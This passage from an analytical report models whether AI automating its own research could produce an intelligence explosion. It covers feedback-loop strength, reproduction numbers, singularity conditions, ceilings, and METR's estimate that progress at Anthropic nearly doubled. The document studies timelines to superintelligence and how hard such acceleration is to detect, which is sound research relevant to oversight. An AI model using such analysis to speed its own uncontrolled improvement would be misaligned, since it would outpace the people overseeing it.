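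Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Analysts usually assume that C = A·T, where C now stands for capability and T for training compute. They therefore calculate algorithmic efficiency as C/T, the part of capability that compute does not explain. Suppose that capability instead follows

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only as long as A is below T:

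| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Efficiency as usually calculated (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

In the first three rows, capability rises in proportion to A. In the fourth, the algorithms are ten times better but capability stays at T², because there is too little compute to make use of them. An AI that improved its own algorithms on fixed chips would stop gaining capability at this point, however high its r had been.

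In the last row, compute doubles without any new inventions. Capability quadruples, and efficiency as usually calculated doubles. An analyst who knew only C and T would credit this gain to researchers. If part of past algorithmic progress arose in this way, every estimate of r based on that calculation is too high.

This extreme case is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between scales. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Without that growth, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

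The slower progress at small scale does not rule this out. The value of 0.37 is based on the assumption that effort on small models grew as fast as effort on large ones. If most of the additional researchers worked on large models, the return at small scale could be much higher, and nobody has published separate figures for the two.

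## How strong the whole loop is now

If AI does all the research, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the research return r decides whether progress accelerates. Today people still do much of the work, so a better algorithm usually adds less to research effort, and r alone doesn't settle this. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by following an improvement around the whole loop, from the algorithm to the model, then to research effort, and then to the next algorithm.

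### Three links

Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. If each per cent of efficiency makes its models c per cent more capable, and each per cent of capability adds s per cent to research effort, then effort rises by s × c per cent. Each per cent of effort eventually brings r per cent more efficiency. The gain that comes back, in per cent, is therefore

k = r × s × c

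This is the loop strength, and its threshold is 1. It corresponds to the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile.

Jones's equation leads to the same condition. The proportional growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>, where R now stands for research effort of every kind. When A rises by 1 per cent, R<sup>λ</sup> rises by λsc per cent and A<sup>−β</sup> falls by β per cent. The growth rate therefore rises if λsc is greater than β, that is, if k is greater than 1. In a fully automated laboratory where AI labour is the only input and the number of chips is fixed, effort rises in proportion to A, so sc is 1 and k equals r.

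The formula combines staff, AI labour and experimental compute into one quantity of effort, an assumption that lets Cunningham and colleagues apply the return on past human research to research by AI. If experiments run short of chips, or if people can't keep up with the tasks that AI can't do, s falls and the loop weakens.

### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. They define capability as e<sup>ECI</sup>, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On this scale, 1 per cent more training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, a figure they take from the effect of training compute in past models. Doubling efficiency or compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Using 10<sup>ECI</sup> instead would raise c and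 lower s by the same factor, so k would stay the same.

With r at about 1, s has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for s, so they use a survey. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Studies had not found a clear gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. That makes k about 0.56.

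The table repeats the calculation for other gains. Its first two rows cover the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Gain in output over 16 ECI points | Gain per point (continuous compounding) | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2 per cent | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 4 per cent | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9 per cent | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | 15 per cent | 1 |

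Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. A laboratory whose staff work four times as fast also does less than four times as much research if its compute stays the same. If labour has a constant weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort only 1.6 times, and k drops to 0.19.

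The calculation also mixes two models. The staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the difference between the scores of Opus 4.8 and 3.7 Sonnet. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate of k too low. The 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points had brought no gain and the last 8 all of it, k would still average 0.56, but its recent value would be 1.1.

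The result is just as sensitive to r. The same fourfold gain puts k at 1.2 if r is 2.1, the value implied by tenfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, and at 0.28 if r is 0.5. The figure of 6.5 is uncertain too, because developers have published little about the training compute of models since 2024 and better algorithms seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

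Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate s from spending. If a laboratory divides its research budget as productively as possible, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 1 per cent times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. The older estimate is that 1 per cent more capability is worth 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more AI labour, which would make s 0.15 to 0.3 times that share. No laboratory has published its share. If it were 10 per cent, k would be only 0.1 to 0.2. With the upper figure of 0.3, k would reach 1 once laboratories spent just over half their research budgets on running AI. With 0.15, k would stay slightly below 1 even if they spent the whole budget on it.

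### Growth below the threshold

A loop with k below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal as long as staff and compute keep growing. Let g<sub>0</sub> be the rate at which capability would grow from these outside inputs alone, and g the rate at which it actually grows. The loop returns k times the current growth, so

g = g<sub>0</sub> + kg, which gives g = g<sub>0</sub>/(1 − k)

This is the multiplier from the chain reaction, applied to growth rates. At k = 0.6, capability grows 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. But if the outside inputs stop growing, progress slows. With k = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then take 15 per cent longer than the last, compared with 41 per cent without the loop.

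The full multiplier takes time to build up. The next table shows the speed of progress as a multiple of its speed before the loop started, if staff and experimental compute triple every year, training compute stays fixed, r is 1, and λ and β are both 0.5. In this scenario, the loop starts suddenly at full strength and works without delay.

| k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
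|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 5 | – | infinite after 3.3 years |

After one year, progress at k = 1.2 is only about a quarter faster than at k = 0.9, although the first loop is heading for a singularity and the second for a constant growth rate. An observer who saw the pace double could not tell from that alone which kind of loop it was.

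### The reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar threshold by asking whether a small extra gain in capability grows or fades over successive development cycles. His reproduction number is

R<sub>AI</sub> = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly an increase in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction, χ, of that gain reaches the next model after review, testing and training. Frontier hardening, σ, is the rate at which further improvement becomes less productive as capability rises. Small gains grow if R<sub>AI</sub> is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

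Anthropic's experience illustrates why χ matters. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck. Faster review would let more of the AI's work reach the next model even if the AI did not improve.

In the simple case of full automation, the reproduction number is the same as the research return. If x is the natural logarithm of A, and C is again the fixed compute that runs the AI researchers, Jones's equation becomes

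dx/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup> · e<sup>λx</sup> · e<sup>−βx</sup>

The factor e<sup>λx</sup> represents feedback with gain λ, and e<sup>−βx</sup> represents hardening at rate β. The ratio of the gain to the hardening rate is λ/β, or r. If AI does only part of the research, the gain becomes λsc and the ratio becomes λsc/β, which equals k. Burtsev's threshold and the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model are therefore the same here.

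The pace of progress is poor evidence about the loop. More staff or a larger budget speeds up research but brings the harder problems sooner, so it cancels out of the ratio. And just above the threshold, an extra gain grows at a rate roughly proportional to R<sub>AI</sub> − 1. If R<sub>AI</sub> were 1.05, that growth would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that start in 2026 and follow capability to AGI and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years and ASI 96. In one scenario R<sub>AI</sub> stays below 1 throughout, but ASI arrives 22 years earlier. In another, R<sub>AI</sub> rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, which still arrives 11 years earlier. He chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts.

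### Money, chips and other laboratories

The loop described so far runs only through algorithms. Developers also earn money from more capable models, which they can spend on chips for training and research. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derive a general condition for linked loops of this kind in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues apply that condition to AI.

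The method starts with a matrix, a table that records how much 1 per cent more of each quantity speeds up the growth of that quantity and the others. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the loops amplify growth together, and growth accelerates if it is greater than 1. Suppose 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency speeds up algorithmic research by 0.6 per cent and chip purchases by 0.5 per cent, while 1 per cent more chips speeds up purchases by 0.6 per cent and research by 0.5 per cent. Neither loop could sustain acceleration on its own. But if both quantities rise by 1 per cent, research and purchases each speed up by 1.1 per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and growth accelerates.

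For AI, Cunningham and colleagues add two terms to k, one for spending on training compute and data and one for spending on research compute. They did not estimate these terms, but their calibration can be used to work out how large they would have to be. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and data are ignored, a k of 0.56 passes the combined threshold once each ECI point raises the budget by about 4 per cent. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year and training compute growing four- to fivefold, the ECI rises by about 17 points a year in their calibration, so better AI would have to double the budget every year.

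A single company might manage that. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year. However, some of that growth comes from customers who are just starting to use AI, and investors fund much of the companies' spending. A company also can't keep growing at this rate once it is a large part of the economy. For the whole world to meet the same condition, AI would have to double economic output every year. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, respondents expected, on average, that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years.

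The money loop is also slower, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main estimate. They describe a faster loop in which AI finds ways to run AI with less compute, so the same chips supply more research labour. The evidence suggests this loop is currently weak. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model and found that their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

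Burtsev applies the same mathematics to improvements that leak between laboratories, as in Hanson's scenario. In Burtsev's simulation of an open research community, three laboratories that are each below the threshold, but have strong exchange between them, go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the open ones put in 20 per cent less effort. Measuring k inside one company can therefore miss part of the loop.

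### Naam's case for a weak loop

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which means a k of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here. His estimate is plausible on the data then available, because the spending method gives the same range if AI labour takes 10 per cent of the research budget, and the survey gives 0.19 if labour has a weight of one third.

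He supports it with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas METR estimated that Mythos Preview did so on three-hour tasks in its coding tests. He also notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

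These figures are good evidence that full automation had not arrived, but k depends on how much more researchers get done when the agent improves, not on how autonomous the agent is. A researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still get several times as much done as without it, and that gain may increase as the agent improves.

Anthropic's automation index has a similar limitation. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking up any staff time, and nothing else changed, the staff could get about 1.35 times as much done. With r at 1, that would satisfy the condition only if Claude had improved by less than two ECI points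 over those six months, whereas a typical gain in the calibration would be about eight. But the index leaves out Claude's help with the rest of the work, so this is not an upper limit on k.

Naam also argued from diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns lower r but do not by themselves put k below 1. Noahpinion also cites Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign yet of speeding up, but newer evidence has weakened it.

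### A doubling at Anthropic

The newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

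If the loop had already reached its full effect and explained the whole acceleration, a factor of 1.9 would imply a k of 0.47. If it explained 80 per cent, k would be 0.42. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, well below METR's central estimate. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Those figures correspond to k values of 0.09, 0.66 and 0.29, so Naam's estimate is still possible, though less likely than it was in September.

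The calculation does not set an upper limit on k either. Anthropic's coding agents had been in use for less than two years, so the loop may not yet have had its full effect. In the earlier table, progress doubles after about a year at k = 1.2 and between the first and second years at k = 0.9. METR's doubling is compatible with a young loop at either value of k, or with an older loop at about 0.5.

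Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that details could help other developers go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. TheZvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Some of the apparent increase between estimates may therefore come from the choice of models.

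*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Under the company's safety policy, Anthropic must observe or expect capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of that research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

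In the simple model, a loop with a k of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore pass its threshold with a loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The criterion is still useful for a safety policy, because faster progress leaves less time for precautions even if the acceleration can't sustain itself. Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In the model, it compounds only if k is at least 1, and neither half of Anthropic's criterion tests for that.

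A test would need to compare how much successive models add to research. METR's informal polls are a first hint. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If this doubling applied to all research effort and r is 1, k was above 1 over that step only if the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of one third, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

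## Shrinking gains, shorter cycles and ceilings

Growth can be explosive even if each improvement cycle yields less than the one before. Progress per month equals the gain per cycle divided by the cycle's length in months, so it rises whenever cycles shorten faster than gains shrink. Suppose the first cycle takes a month and adds one unit of capability, and each later cycle adds 10 per cent less than the last but takes 20 per cent less time. Progress per month then rises by 12.5 per cent with each cycle, and by the eleventh cycle it is 3.2 times what it was in the first.

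The total gain can still be small. In this example it never exceeds 10 units, and all the cycles together take five months. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, would still call this a singularity, because their definition includes cases in which the speed of improvement becomes infinite while capability stays finite. Ord uses the word only if capability passes every finite level.

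### When a singularity is possible

The growth equations in the earlier sections assume that every tiny gain speeds up research at once. In a real loop, a gain has no effect on the research until the improved system takes over. Ord therefore models improvement as a sequence of separate steps, each with its own gain and its own cycle time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

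- The cycle times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

He names the condition on cycle times after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

If the cycle times have no finite total, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't rise by more than that total, however many cycles there are. If the cycle times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and capability passes every finite level before the period ends. A loop that fails one of these two conditions can't make up for it by doing very well on the other.

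Gains that halve each cycle (1, ½, ¼ and so on) add up to no more than twice the first gain. Shorter cycles bring the process to that limit sooner but don't raise it.

Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink more slowly and have no finite total. The third and fourth together exceed ½, as do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the sum eventually passes any number. If the cycle times halve, starting from one month, both conditions hold and there is a singularity at two months. The 22nd cycle takes only about one second, and the total gain by then is about 3.7 units. No physical system could get anywhere near this mathematical singularity, because even if cycles could shrink to the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, the total gain would only reach 5.7 units.

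Growing gains with a fixed cycle time have the opposite result. If capability starts at 1 and increases every month by its own square, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, then reaches 10.7 trillion after six months. The percentage growth rate rises every month, but there is no singularity, because only finitely many months pass before any date. The continuous version, dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, reaches infinity after one month, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

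In the sixth month of this example, capability doubles on average every 1.4 days, although a cycle still takes a month. Ord therefore warns against confusing doubling time with cycle time. The singularity dates calculated earlier from Jones's equation came from adding up ever shorter doubling times, and they hold only if the cycle time also shrinks towards zero.

Cycle times must also shrink fast enough to keep the total time finite. Cycle times of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on of a month shrink too slowly. About 91,000 cycles fit in the first year, but the total time grows without limit as cycles are added. If the times fall with the square of the cycle number (1, ¼, ⅑ and so on), infinitely many cycles take only 1.64 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar threshold in 1999 for successive generations of computers.

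Ord gives two examples that show how sharp the distinction is. In one loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. In the other, it takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> months and adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity. But if A starts at 1, the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits after about two months, while the second has gained only about 309 units after eight years, less than five months before its singularity. The theorem separates finite from infinite growth, but it doesn't determine how much capability a loop produces within a human lifetime.

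### Lower returns on more effort

Progress can also speed up while each unit of effort achieves less, if effort grows fast enough, as in the earlier example of AI agents that come to need less computing power per hour.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the return can fall a long way while progress accelerates. Each time software doubles, the pace of progress doubles p(1 − 1/r) times, where r is their version of the research return and p is the number of times the pace doubles when AI labour doubles. If r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, software has to double between five and six times for the pace to double once. Five doublings of software multiply AI labour by 32 but the pace by only 1.9, so progress per unit of labour falls to about a seventeenth of its earlier level.

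### The first model of shrinking doubling times

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described how a research community made partly of machines could shorten its own doubling times. Computing costs were then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones, each halving would take only two years. His model consists of two equations:

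dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the research community, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant 0.173 makes the cost of computing halve every four years while c is 1. Spending adds AI researchers, the larger community makes computing cheaper, and the same spending then buys more researchers.

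If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

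Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. After forty years of halving, 10,000 such machines would cost about $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the community's capacity could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

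The version with doublings after two years, one year and half a year is Ord's simplification. It gives each cycle a definite length and satisfies both conditions of his theorem. The original equations contain no cycle time, so a better design lowers the price of computers as soon as someone thinks of it. They also assume that a community of fixed size can keep halving costs at the same pace forever. Later data contradict this, showing that chip research has become less productive. In an afterword, Solomonoff mentioned an effect that could make progress faster than the equations predict. He expected a machine with many times a scientist's capacity to be more productive than an equivalent number of separate scientists, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while people have to put them into words.

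### What a delay does

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay between a gain in capability and the resulting increase in research labour to a model based on Jones's equation. It proves that any such delay, however short, prevents a singularity. Growth still accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, the total number of doublings is multiplied by about r during each delay. With r at 1.386, the paper's illustrative value, 10 doublings become about 14 after one more delay, then 19, then 27.

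Burtsev finds a related limit on how fast an extra gain can amplify itself. The gain returns after a delay τ, multiplied by at most the reproduction number R<sub>AI</sub>, so its continuous growth rate can't exceed

ln R<sub>AI</sub>/τ

With R<sub>AI</sub> at 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5<sup>2</sup> = 2.25 a year. Faster research only brings growth closer to this limit. If research moves at a pace where rising difficulty alone would shrink an extra gain at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, then with feedback the gain grows by a factor of 1.34 a year. Ten times the research throughput raises the factor to 1.97, and a hundred times raises it to 2.21. Halving the delay to three months would raise the limit to about 5.

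A laboratory that wants to amplify its gains faster must eventually shorten its improvement cycles, but Ord thinks cycle times are very unlikely to approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and better pretraining takes months.

Suppose the first cycle takes 26 weeks, each later one is 10 per cent shorter, and every cycle makes the system 10 per cent more capable. Without a minimum cycle time, the system reaches a singularity after 260 weeks. If no cycle can take less than a week, the system reaches that floor in week 250, when it is 19 times as capable as at the start. From then on, its capability grows exponentially, by a factor of about 142 a year, compared with 1.21 at the initial cycle time. The floor rules out a singularity, but people would still find the growth extremely hard to follow.

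The minimum length of the main cycle probably depends on how long it takes to train and test a new model. In one variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, training runs have to become half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. The developer has to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs instead of making the models better. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times, but this hardly changes their forecasts.

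The variant makes acceleration harder but sets no minimum length for a training run. A three-month run whose length halved ten times would take about two hours. The small effect in their model therefore doesn't show that a strict minimum would matter little. Some experiments may also need a certain amount of time however efficient they are, such as tests of how a system behaves over several weeks of work.

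### Ceilings and phases

Capability may also have an upper limit, and Ord lists several places where it could lie. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict everything. Below that level, the energy of the solar system, the best possible silicon chip or the best possible neural network could each set a limit. An AI might also stall because it lacks data on skills that people rarely write down, or because of some weakness in the system that started the process. Ord points out that an explosion could therefore end far below perfect rationality, and that two explosions with different starting points could end at different levels.

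An explosion can continue for some time before a ceiling stops it. Burtsev models a ceiling by letting research get harder without limit as capability approaches a frontier. The reproduction number then falls below 1 at some point before the frontier, which ends the self-amplification. In one of his illustrative scenarios, this happens two thirds of the way to the frontier, after AGI and before superintelligence. Superintelligence still arrives only 2.7 years after AGI, compared with 72 years without feedback.

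The frontier in his model applies to one research paradigm. A new architecture or theory could move it outwards and raise the reproduction number again, so growth could come in several bursts. Each burst would appear to be approaching a final limit until the next discovery.

A shortage of infrastructure would delay superintelligence only if computing capacity took longer to grow than the software took to develop. Burtsev considers a case in which superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI, capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year, and the software takes nearly 12 years. If capacity is eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it reaches the required level in about 10 years, so the hardware causes no delay. If capacity starts at only twice what AGI needs, it takes almost 16 years to reach that level and becomes the bottleneck.

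Ord combines a floor on cycle time and a ceiling on capability into a trajectory he considers quite plausible. Progress is exponential while people do all the research. As AI takes over, cycles shorten and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once cycles can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it nears its ceiling. This sequence assumes that each cycle yields about the same percentage gain until the ceiling is close. Growth would therefore stop accelerating while research was still fully automated and capability was still far from its ceiling.

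### How far progress might run

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress a software-only explosion could produce before it fades. They start from the moment a developer has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold compute constant and assume that the research return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. They then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges:

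| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Research return (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of AI labour on the pace of progress (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from the developer having 900 times as much research labour. A survey of five researchers implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

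The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. By one estimate, a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup> brain operations in a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, so matching human learning would make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They multiply this by another 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> to allow for learning more efficiently than people do. For example, the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections but receives only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too little for its size by the rules that apply to language models. An AI could also study better material and use learning methods that are impossible in a brain.

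These estimates go far beyond experience. The largest past gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is a factor of about 100, over three years. They also multiply several uncertain factors, some of which may overlap, so they cut the upper end of their range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> and call the result a "massive remaining uncertainty".

In their main forecast, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone produces at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it produces at least ten years' worth. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They assume that software has recently accounted for half of all progress, so getting three years' worth of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

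One can check how much of this forecast depends on the feedback loop by supposing that the initial speed-up simply lasts, with no acceleration or slowdown, until software reaches the ceiling. Three years of progress in one year then requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a probability of 60 per cent in their distribution. The table compares the two calculations:

| Progress | Davidson and Houlden's model | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
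|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The best-known figure, a 60 per cent chance of three years of progress in one, is almost the same without any feedback. Progress slows from the start in about 40 per cent of the model's runs, and these offset the runs in which it accelerates. The figure mostly reflects the assumption about what a sudden 900-fold increase in labour would do. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes, since only acceleration can produce ten years of progress in four months.

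The middle values produce only a mild acceleration. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance, or just under two years' worth of progress. By then the pace has risen only a quarter to a third above its initial eightfold level, and after that it declines. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption of a steady fall in r could be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop early because further improvements need huge experiments, or hold up until the ceiling is very close.

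Holding compute constant makes the forecast cautious, because developers would probably keep adding chips. The sudden start is less realistic, as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled by October 2026, well before full automation, suggests a more gradual one. Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual start, in which the boost builds up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59 per cent, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. They attribute the increase to this version's higher values of r and greater distance to the ceiling.

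### Evidence from a finite stretch

Measuring returns over a limited period cannot establish whether a process leads to a singularity. Ord explains that the answer depends on the whole curve, including capability levels no system has reached, and that faster growth in one part of it can make up for slow growth in another.

Two hypothetical systems both start at capability A = 1. The first improves at √A a year until A reaches 100, which is slower than exponential growth, and then at a speed proportional to A<sup>1.5</sup>. The second improves at A<sup>1.5</sup> a year until A reaches 100, and then at a speed proportional to √A. Neither system's speed jumps at the change. The first reaches infinity after 38 years and the second never does, even though measurements below 100 would suggest that the first is fading and the second exploding.

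Ruling out a singularity therefore requires evidence about capability levels beyond those already observed. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators use logged data to estimate how strongly the speed of improvement rises with capability, and certify a system as safe if the estimate stays below a threshold. Such a certificate would be valid only if the relationship stayed the same at higher levels. Their other approach derives limits on the speed of improvement from a facility's power supply, memory and bandwidth. It is more useful here because these limits apply at every level of capability, as long as nobody expands the facility.

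Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as evidence against it. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity is changing and how far cycle times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their cycle times. But he expects measurements close to a threshold to be too imprecise to predict what will happen.

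Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to distinguish accelerating from steady exponential growth. The observer knows the initial rate of improvement, sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide between two fully specified alternatives. With the growth parameters they use for illustration and a 5 per cent chance of error either way, their formula implies that the observer would need to see about 29 improvements of 10 per cent each. By then, capability would have risen about 16-fold and, on average, two thirds of the time to the model's singularity would have passed. With improvements of 1 per cent each, the observer would need about 129 but could decide after roughly 40 per cent of the time to the singularity. Real observers know much less, and the test can't rule out a later change in the growth curve.

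Local evidence is much more useful for predicting the next few cycles. Of the two systems with reversed exponents, the second reaches a hundredfold gain in less than two years, while the first takes 18 years. The first overtakes the second only about six weeks before its own singularity in year 38. Anyone using the early measurements to prepare for the next decade would have been right to worry more about the second system.

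## How the scale of capability changes the verdict

Whether gains per cycle count as equal depends on the scale used to measure capability. Researchers can agree on how to rank a set of AI systems and still have no agreed way to measure how much better one is than the next. Ord considers this problem less widely recognised than the dispute over what intelligence is.

### Chess ratings

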